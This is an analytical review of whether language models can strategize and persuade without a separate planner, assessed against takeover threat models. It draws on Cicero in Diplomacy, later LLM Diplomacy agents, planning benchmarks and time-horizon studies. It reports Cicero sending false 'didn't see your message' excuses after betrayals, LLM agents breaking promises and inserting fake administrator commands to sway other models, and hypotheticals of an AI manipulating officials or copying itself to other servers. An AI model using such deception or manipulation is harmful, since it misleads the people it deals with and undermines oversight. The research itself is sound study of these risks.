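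If the whole system were rewarded based on what people did over several months, it would also have the incentive that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. It could earn more reward by making people more dependent on the conversations or easier to persuade later, and it would have much better means of doing so than a choice between three news sources.

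## Language models joined to planning systems

A planner can decide what a language model should ask people for. One of Baum's examples of a language model joined to a planner was Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Meta released the code, other researchers have tested Cicero against people, and its planning and language parts are separate enough to compare what each contributed.

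### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players exchange private, non-binding messages and then reveal their orders simultaneously.

All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally fails unless a second unit, which can belong to another player, supports it. To gain territory, players therefore need help from rivals who may be planning to attack them.

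In two-player games such as chess and Go, a program can become almost unbeatable by playing against copies of itself. Self-play works less well when success depends on human allies, because the program may learn conventions that people don't share. One self-play program was better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people. Cicero's planner therefore had to stay close to the way people play.

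### From the board to a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in December 2022, describe a loop that runs throughout each negotiation:

1. Cicero predicts how each player is likely to move, given the board and the conversation so far. It learned to do this from records of human games.
2. The planner adjusts the predictions for what each player stands to gain, then chooses Cicero's best orders in response.
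3. Cicero turns the plan into an "intent", a list of moves for itself and for the player it may write to. Its own moves are the ones it currently plans to make. For the other player, it picks the move that would help Cicero most out of those the player might plausibly make.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage the plan.
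6. Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation ends, it plays its latest plan.

The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After general training on internet text, it learned from almost 13 million messages that people exchanged in online games. The researchers used a second model to label each message with the moves it implied, which taught the language model to connect words with plans. Given a plan to enter Bulgaria with another player's help, for example, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

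Expert players judged the messages in 126 situations and found 93 per cent consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a version of the model that received neither the plan nor the state of the board. In small tests, one of the filters caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages, and another caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how the other players would react to each message and blocked any that made Cicero's plan less valuable, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack.

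In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. In the first version, England agreed, and Cicero estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would retreat and began to withdraw. In the second, England replied that it could not trust France, and Cicero estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that England would attack and attacked first. In the third, England agreed on condition that Cicero also moved its armies out of two coastal provinces. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies in place because the planner calculated that moving them would leave it too exposed.

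### How the planner weighs habit against advantage

The planner's predictions come from a method called piKL. It assumes that people want to do well but also tend to play as people usually do. The chance that a player chooses an action a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability of the action according to a model of human play, Q(a) is the player's expected result from it, and λ sets how strongly the rule favours human-like play. "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The rule follows from assuming that each player maximises expected value minus λ times this divergence.

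Suppose a neighbour can hold back or attack. People in this position hold back 80 per cent of the time (τ = 0.8) and attack 20 per cent (τ = 0.2), but attacking is worth more (Q = 2, against 1 for holding back). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each by their sum gives about 60 per cent for holding back and 40 per cent for attacking. With λ = 0.5, holding back falls to about 35 per cent and attacking rises to about 65. A very large λ would leave the human figures of 80 and 20 almost unchanged, while a λ close to zero would make an attack almost certain.

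The value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results until the predictions settle.

Conversation affects the predictions through τ. If the neighbour promises peace, the model of human play might raise the chance of holding back to 95 per cent, and piKL with λ = 1 would then predict about 87 per cent. But if attacking were worth 5 instead of 2, piKL would predict a 74 per cent chance of attack despite the promise. Cicero can therefore discount a promise without a separate lie detector when breaking it would benefit the player who made it.

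Cicero predicted that other players would behave like people. For its own orders, it used a related rule with λ set to just 0.003, so human habits affected its choice only when two options were almost equally good.

### Cicero's results against people

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Over 40 games between August and October 2022, it scored 25.8 per cent on average, more than double the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 human opponents. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing against a machine, although one player said afterwards that they were suspicious of one of its accounts. The short negotiations may have helped to hide its mistakes.

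Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest because its messages reflected what it planned to do when it sent them. It could still mislead people, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project. He describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. When Cicero was about to betray someone, an honest message would have warned the victim, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero sent nothing. If it had annoyed a player it still needed, it often opened the next negotiation by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept cooperating, unless they had heard it before.

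Zijlstra presumes that the language model picked up the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. Cicero's false excuses were an unintended result of combining a filter that blocked inconvenient truths with a model that imitated people. This account is one participant's recollection, though, and he gives no count of the excuses.

### How much of the success came from persuasion

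Cicero could get a high score by talking well or by moving its pieces well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its advantage was somewhat smaller than this makes it look, because it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. But it also finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, with every power. The averages were 7.9 to 1.0 for Austria but only 4.1 to 3.9 for Italy.

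To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient carried it out and had not already planned to. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's suggestions to people. Cicero was also hard to persuade, and people's suggestions to it succeeded only 8.6 per cent of the time.

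Cicero was also less deceptive than people. The researchers' software detected a broken commitment in 0.8 per cent of its messages to people, compared with 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. By their own account, people also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5 per cent of their messages, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to each other.

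Some of this mistrust may have come from the set-up. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew a machine was taking part, and they could usually tell which opponents it controlled. People might also be reluctant to help whoever is winning, which was often Cicero. The measurements were also rough, since only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and the success rate for suggestions between people is based on roughly 40 successful ones.

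In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and three of them could send messages. Some used Cicero's ordinary messages, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these conditions gained only 0.2 supply centres over playing in silence, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia, an average power, gained 2.8 centres. But the recipients were also copies of Cicero, which was harder to persuade than people were, so these games may understate how much messages help against human players.

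Jonathan May, one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He attributed Cicero's success to its extensive exposure to Diplomacy and its ability to choose the right moves, and said it struggled to be really convincing or duplicitous.

### Whether language supplied the influence

On this evidence, Cicero does not fit the division of labour that Baum's conjecture suggests. It had one part for language and another for strategy, but it seems to have won most of its games through strategy, and it was less persuasive than ordinary players.

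This is weak evidence about today's language models, however. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, has about three times as many parameters as Cicero's language model. The models that beat champion debaters in 2026 were far more capable, and a Cicero built around one of them might persuade much better. Nobody appears to have tried this in games against people.

A more lasting difficulty is that influence and strategy are hard to separate. In Diplomacy, a good offer gives the other player a reason to accept it, and finding one takes planning. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gaining supply centres that year (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Compliments (0.15)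 and sharing personal thoughts (0.13) had weaker correlations. The correlations are all modest, and players already doing well may have more moves to discuss. Still, they suggest that the substance of a proposal matters at least as much as charm.

A planner can influence people without language. Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. In one game against Zijlstra, it moved into his territory, which usually means war, but then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although this had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of alliance, began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Its actions alone had won his trust, though this one game doesn't establish that Diplodocus planned the whole sequence.

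### Diplomacy agents without a separate planner

By 2025, researchers had language models choosing the moves themselves. One such agent, DipLLM, plays without messages. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, and the number of combinations can exceed 10<sup>64</sup>. DipLLM handles this by choosing orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen, much as a language model writes a sentence one word at a time.

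*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the model of that name with Cicero's model for choosing moves. Neither model used a planner to search during the game. In matches among several Diplomacy programs, DipLLM scored 23.0 per cent and Cicero's model scored 20.8 per cent. DipLLM also won more than an equal share (one in seven) of its games against six copies of Cicero that used search.

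DipLLM's training data came from a planner, so it doesn't clearly show that a language model can do without one. The researchers ran a version of piKL on many positions and trained the language model to reproduce its choices. Against six copies of an older program, the fully trained model scored 29.4 per cent. Without that training, it scored 9.9 per cent when it chose orders one unit at a time and 0.2 per cent when it chose them all at once. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5 per cent as much training data as Cicero, though they inferred Cicero's figure from the computing hardware it used.

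General-purpose language models can also play the full game of Diplomacy, including sending messages, without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and records each model's goals, relationships and private diary. Each model decides whom to write to, what to say and which orders to give.

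In the main test, a model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter language model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best. But between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid, even though the software had listed the valid ones. Small models also wasted many turns by ordering their units to stay put. Mistral-Small did this with 59 per cent of its orders, and with 24 per cent after the researchers rewrote its instructions to call for aggressive play. Similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. The models could evidently play better than they did by default, but a person had to work out the instructions that made them do so.

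The four models that Duffy and colleagues checked for reliability broke 35 to 51 per cent of their promises, as judged by another language model. They broke promises to support a unit or join an attack most often, 60 to 78 per cent of the time. The models often got support orders wrong, and some may have lost track of promises they had made, so the broken promises are not necessarily evidence of scheming. The figures are not comparable with those for Cicero, which count broken commitments as a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise.

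Exchanging messages may even have held some models back. O3 scored about the same as Kimi K2, another strong model, when players could send messages, but did clearly better without them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

In one exhibition game, according to Every's *would your llm ever lie to you*, o3 led a coalition against Germany, secretly kept Germany from being eliminated, and then won. Every, the company that launched the project, also found that Anthropic's Claude models often preferred peace to victory. One game does not show how often o3 could do this, or whether it had planned the ending from the start.

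| Agent | What chooses the moves | What writes the messages | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | A planner | A small language model, following the planner's intent | People in an online league | 25.8%, against an equal share of 14.3% |
| DipLLM | A language model trained on a planner's choices | Nothing; it plays in silence | Other Diplomacy programs | 23.0%, against 20.8% for Cicero's model without search |
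| General-purpose models | The language model | The same language model | Six copies of a small language model | Larger models did better; 6–14% of orders were invalid |

It is unclear from these results whether any general-purpose language model now plays the full game better than Cicero. DipLLM's matches had no messages, and Duffy and colleagues did not test their models against Cicero or people. The models they tested are also from 2025, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China, in which Claude Opus 4.6 controls all seven states. Games like this can show how copies of a model treat one another, but not how well the model would do against a person or a dedicated planner.

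Reinforcement learning may teach a single model both to negotiate and to plan. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how agents' messages change during such training, including that agents increasingly offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments and rally others against a shared enemy. If these hypotheses hold, training a model to do well at a game could also make its attempts at influence more skilful, even if no one trains it to persuade.

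### The language model as executive

In Cicero, the language model puts the planner's decisions into words. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a line of research that uses language models in this way, as an interface to strategic software. In a later design, the language model itself chooses the actions and calls on other software for help.

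A developer gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. Ordinary software carries out each command the model writes and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. ChemCrow, which Baum also mentioned, works this way with chemistry tools. A planner can be one of the tools, but the language model controls when it runs and whether its plan is used. Developers can also add a separate program that checks the model's plans.

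Suppose a company wants a town council to approve a new data centre. To use Cicero's design, its engineers would first have to build a model of the council that included each member's choices and the value of every outcome. The planner might then calculate that one member's vote was decisive and that she would trade it for a new bus route, and the language model would write to her. In the executive design, the language model could read the council's minutes, decide which member to approach, write to her and change tactics after her reply. It could start the same day, but its judgement of the council might be badly wrong.

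The two designs keep the goal in different places. Cicero's goal is in the planner, as a numerical estimate of how good each position is. Other players' messages can change Cicero's predictions of their moves, but not what counts as winning. An executive model's goal comes from written instructions and from tendencies left by its training. This makes it easy to give the model a new goal, but other people's messages enter the same stream of text as the instructions, and the model may follow them by mistake.

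Duffy and colleagues tested a weakness of this kind by having a model play a power that all the others regarded as an enemy and telling it to win them over. When it inserted a fake command from an administrator into its messages, it improved another player's attitude towards it in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent when it told ordinary lies. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, so larger models may be harder to fool.

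The designs also differ in how they choose whom to influence. Cicero had separate modules that decided when to write and to whom, but the game limited it to six possible recipients. An executive model makes this choice itself, and outside a game it may have to choose among thousands of people. Working out who controls a server, and which of their colleagues might help, could matter more than writing a good message. Cicero never had to do this, and neither did the models in most persuasion experiments, in which researchers supplied the listener.

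Cicero's design fails mainly where its planner's model of the world is too simple. An intent can list moves but cannot represent asking a question, explaining a decision or revealing a secret at the right moment. Cicero also evaluated messages only for their effect on the current turn, not for their effect on its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. The design would be hard to extend beyond games. Diplomacy has fixed rules, a score and millions of recorded messages, but nobody has a comparable simulator of a government or an AI company.

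An executive model doesn't need such a simulator, because it can draw on what it learned from text about how companies and governments work. It is more likely to fail by taking invalid steps, forgetting commitments and planning poorly, and these errors can accumulate over a long task. How dangerous such a system could be therefore depends heavily on how well the language model itself can plan.

A developer could also use a planner to train the executive model and then leave the planner out of the finished system, as Xu and colleagues did with DipLLM. Anyone who looked for a planner in that system would find only a language model, even though much of the model's strategic skill came from a planner.

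## Strategic planning: whether language models still need another kind of AI

Baum suggested that strategizing might need another kind of AI, largely because language models from 2022 to 2024 had failed tests of simple planning. The best models now match specialized planning programs on much harder versions of those tests. But the tests have exact rules and no opponents, so they are better evidence about planning than about strategy.

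### Stacking blocks, in plain words and in disguise

Researchers often test planning with puzzles that have exact rules, so that a program can check whether a plan works. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) bases its puzzles on a long-running competition between planning programs. In the best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, a single hand moves blocks around a table. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot move a block that has another on top of it.

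Suppose the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. The shortest plan has four steps. The table shows them beside the same steps in Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the problem.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object D from object C |
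| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb object D |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object C |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome object C from object A |

The two versions differ only in their wording. In the reworded version, "object C craves object A" means that C is on top of A, and "harmony" means an empty hand. The prompt still gives every rule, such as that "attack" requires "harmony". A conventional planner uses only the rules, so it does equally well on both versions.

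GPT-4 solved the plain version of this example, though it wasted two steps by moving the red block to the table first. Across 600 problems with three to five blocks, it produced a working plan 34.3 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 4.3 per cent on the disguised version, and to 2 per cent when random strings replaced the words. Problems with short solutions were not clearly easier for it than those with long ones, which suggests that it was not searching for a plan step by step.

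Newer models improved on the plain problems but hardly at all on the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, by September 2024, the best ordinary language model scored 62.6 per cent on the plain problems. No such model had reached 5 per cent on the disguised ones.

### Why the models failed, and a way around it

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both studies, thinks that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they recall plans resembling the one they need without working out whether the steps fit together. As evidence, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, cite the collapse in models' performance on disguised problems, which lack the familiar words that would prompt the right memory. They also point out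 that a model uses the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Some problems need far more computation than others, so a model that answers at once cannot be working them all out.

They offer an explanation for why so many people believed that models could plan. Planning requires knowing which actions are available and combining them so that one step does not spoil another. Language models have plenty of the knowledge. Asked for a wedding plan, a model will make sensible suggestions such as a venue, a caterer and invitations. The couple will sort out any clashes themselves, such as a venue that does not allow outside caterers, so nobody notices that the model left out the harder part, making the steps work together.

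In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them, and asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse because it sometimes rejected a correct one.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which other software does the checking:

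1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Some are programs that check whether every step is possible and the plan reaches the goal. Others judge matters of style or preference, and these can be language models.
3. A controller turns the objections into a new prompt.
4. The language model tries again, until the critics that check correctness accept the plan or the attempts run out.

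With up to 15 rounds of proposing plans for a critic to check, language models solved 82 per cent of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70 per cent of problems about moving packages between cities. They still solved only about 10 per cent of disguised Blocksworld problems, because a critic can reject bad plans but cannot help if the model never proposes a good one.

Part (c) of Baum's conjecture says that strategizing and intelligence amplification need other kinds of AI. LLM-Modulo supports the weaker claim that the language model needs a verifier, which is usually much simpler than a planner. But somebody has to write the verifier, which is practical only where the rules are known. No program can check whether a plan to win over a regulator will work. If language models could plan only with a verifier's help, their planning would be largely confined to problems that people had already formalised,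 which would be reassuring about the risk of takeover.

### Reasoning before answering

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model". Such a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Each token still gets the same amount of computation, but the model can write a few hundred tokens for an easy problem and tens of thousands for a hard one. It can also drop an approach that has failed and start again. This greatly weakens the argument about fixed computation, which applied to models that answer at once.

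Developers train models to use this working well through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the model makes several attempts at a problem, something outside the model scores them, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. The scorer can be a program that compares the answer with the correct one, runs tests on code or checks a mathematical proof. If no exact check exists, it can be another trained model. If a model gets an algebra problem right in three of 16 attempts, for example, training shifts it slightly towards the reasoning in those three. After many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as going back over a doubtful step, become more common.

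This is much like LLM-Modulo, except that the verifier is used during training. Kambhampati and colleagues had suggested that plans approved by verifiers would make good training data. The trained model can plan without the verifier, even on problems that have no verifier, but there is no guarantee that its plans are correct.

The early results were impressive but uneven. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, within a week of its release. It solved 97.8 per cent of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, or 37.3 per cent when the disguise used random strings. On 110 larger, undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6 per cent. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.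 Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

### Language models against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight areas, including versions of Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, so they could not pass the work to a planner. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

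| System | Type | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Gemini's lead over them on the plain problems is small and uneven. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four of the eight areas and lost in the other four. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but 16 problems about planetary rovers to Scorpion Maidu's 31. The planners also had only one processor core and half an hour per problem, while the models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. The test accepted any plan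 that worked, but Corrêa and colleagues say that planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

The results on the disguised problems are the strongest evidence against the retrieval explanation, because Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when the familiar words were removed. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the original area, such as Blocksworld, from the structure of the rules. In four areas it never did this, and it solved only seven fewer problems there than with the original wording. Memory may still have helped in the other four.

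An external planner now helps some language models a lot but doesn't help others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with a method built around PDDL, the formal language that planners take as input. On four sets of PlanBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without the method. GPT-5.4 did much better with the method than alone, getting a perfect score on three of the four sets.

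Some planning skills may also improve less with this kind of progress. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 1,040 questions of eight types. Two separate abilities best explained the models' answers. The first is following the consequences of individual actions, and the second is seeing the overall structure of a problem, such as whether a situation can ever arise or what must happen on the way to a goal. Larger models that reasoned for longer improved at the first ability but barely at the second.

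In Huang and colleagues' statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 90 per cent chance on the first and a 20 per cent chance on the second would answer correctly 18 per cent of the time. The second ability matters for strategy because someone planning a long campaign needs to know which goals are out of reach and which steps are unavoidable. But the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the weakness may not extend to the leading commercial models.

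### Longer tasks

In a real project, an agent has to not only find a plan but also carry it out, notice what has gone wrong and change course. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

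METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell how much further the newest models have gone.

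Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, and METR also reports 80 per cent horizons, which are several times shorter. In a simplified form of the curve that METR fits, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours. If the curve held at the extremes, the 99 per cent horizon would be about 10 minutes. A takeover attempt might have to succeed at many things in a row without anyone noticing a mistake, so the 80 and 99 per cent horizons may be more relevant than the 50 per cent horizon.

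METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that METR's tasks come from software engineering and research. AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the growth in time horizons as a reported measurement, not a settled law. It also describes disagreement over what counts as the same task for models of different generations, and over whether time horizons carry over to messier work outside a benchmark.

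One reason for doubt is that agents often fail to recover from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which sorts 6,967 mistakes by type, finds that agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5 per cent of runs. In 38.5 per cent, they never detected it and carried on. The mistakes that started a failure were most often errors of reasoning and planning. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Both findings can be true, since agents may have become much better at recovering and still be bad at it.

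*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), released in October, tested 15 leading models on 77 long tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. The models had trouble turning partial solutions into complete ones. Many runs made progress for hours without finishing, and a large part of the total cost went on the last hour of tasks that the models failed to solve.

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can sustain a plan with no fixed end. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date, and the models rarely recovered. Those models are now well behind the best, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens today. METR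 reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had coordinated over several days.

### Unfamiliar games

A model might do well on familiar tasks because its training covered something similar. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to rule this out by placing an AI agent in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent.

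On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that press reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

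Memory seems to account for most of the difference. In the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect that OpenAI saw in July. Both harnesses only manage what the model remembers and leave it to choose the moves, so neither is a planner. A model that keeps losing its earlier conclusions may therefore look like a bad planner when it mainly needs better record-keeping, which ordinary software can provide.

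ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra worked out these rules by playing, whereas a conventional planner needs somebody to supply them before it can start.

### Opponents who adapt

Blocksworld tests planning without an opponent, whereas Baum's definition of strategizing includes intelligent opponents, who hide their intentions, learn from what they see and change their behaviour in response. Suppose an AI system plans to copy itself to another company's servers with the help of a particular engineer. A planning test can show whether the system can put the necessary steps in order, but not what it would do if the engineer became suspicious, pretended to cooperate and alerted her manager.

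Nearly all recent evidence concerns planning in the narrower sense. The planning competitions, time-horizon tasks and ARC-AGI-3 contain many obstacles but no one deliberately working against the agent. Games between players come closer to the broader sense. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports a tournament of 50 strategic games between 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know whom they were playing, so they could not study an opponent's habits or build a false reputation.

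*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in Competitive Taboo, a word game whose roles need different skills, OpenAI's o3 was good at interpreting what the other player had revealed but weaker at predicting and steering what that player would do next. This weakness matters because social manipulation depends on steering people. O3 dates from 2025, though, and training aimed at foresight improved models' results in a cooperative game in the same study. Diplomacy tests longer relationships between opponents, but in the available experiments the general-purpose models mostly played against a small language model.

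This gap in the evidence does not favour part (c), because other kinds of AI have not been shown to strategize in the real world either. Planners and game-playing programs such as AlphaGo excel when the rules and possible moves are known, but none has planned a political campaign or a business takeover from start to finish. The claim that language models need another kind of AI for strategy depends on another kind being able to supply it, which so far is true only in games.

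### The case for world models

Some sceptics think language models will reach a limit, however well they do on benchmarks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2022 that "scaling is not enough", as Baum notes. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a system built around a world model, a component that learns to predict how different actions will change a situation. Another component would score the predicted outcomes, and the system would search for the actions that led to the best ones. The system would be a planner that learns its model of the world instead of getting it from a programmer. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that LeCun still did not consider language models a viable route to human-level intelligence.

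His first main argument is that text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by watching and handling things, so a system that learns mostly from text will have a poor grasp of cause and effect. His second is that a model that produces its answer one token at a time may drift off course because small errors accumulate. If each step of a plan had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-step plan would be right only about 13 per cent of the time.

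The argument that errors accumulate has become harder to sustain. The reasoning models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. The error rate would have to be about 0.04 per cent per step for even a 50 per cent chance of getting 1,729 steps right. Errors are also not independent when a model can correct its working before it answers. But an agent that acts as it goes cannot always undo a step, and the finding that agents often miss their first mistake gives LeCun's argument more support on such tasks.

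Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 partly counters the argument about cause and effect, because it shows that a language model can build an accurate model of an unfamiliar world by acting in it. But those worlds are small and follow exact rules, whereas the behavior of people and physical objects cannot be summarized in a page of shorthand. A takeover might depend less on physical understanding than LeCun's argument suggests, at least in its early stages, because persuading people, moving money and breaking into computers can all be done through text. An AI system that had to run factories and power stations without human help would need much more physical understanding.

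### What counts as another kind of AI

Part of this dispute is about classification, so researchers who agree about every score could still disagree about whether Baum was right. Valmeekam and colleagues classified o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and guessed that it worked rather like AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves on a board. On that view, a different technology learned to plan and language models never did. Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reason at length before answering, and counted them as language models that had learned to plan.

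Reasoning models are better classed as language models than as another kind of AI. A reasoning model is still a network that learned from text and produces text one token at a time, and developers were using reinforcement learning to train chatbots well before o1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for the model. If every model trained this way counted as another kind of AI, Baum's conjecture would apply to hardly any leading language models.

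Sceptics who said in 2024 that planning would need something from outside ordinary language-model training could still fairly claim to have been right on an important point. Learning to predict text did not produce reliable planning, even in very large models, and the large gains came with a training method that also underlies the best game-playing programs.

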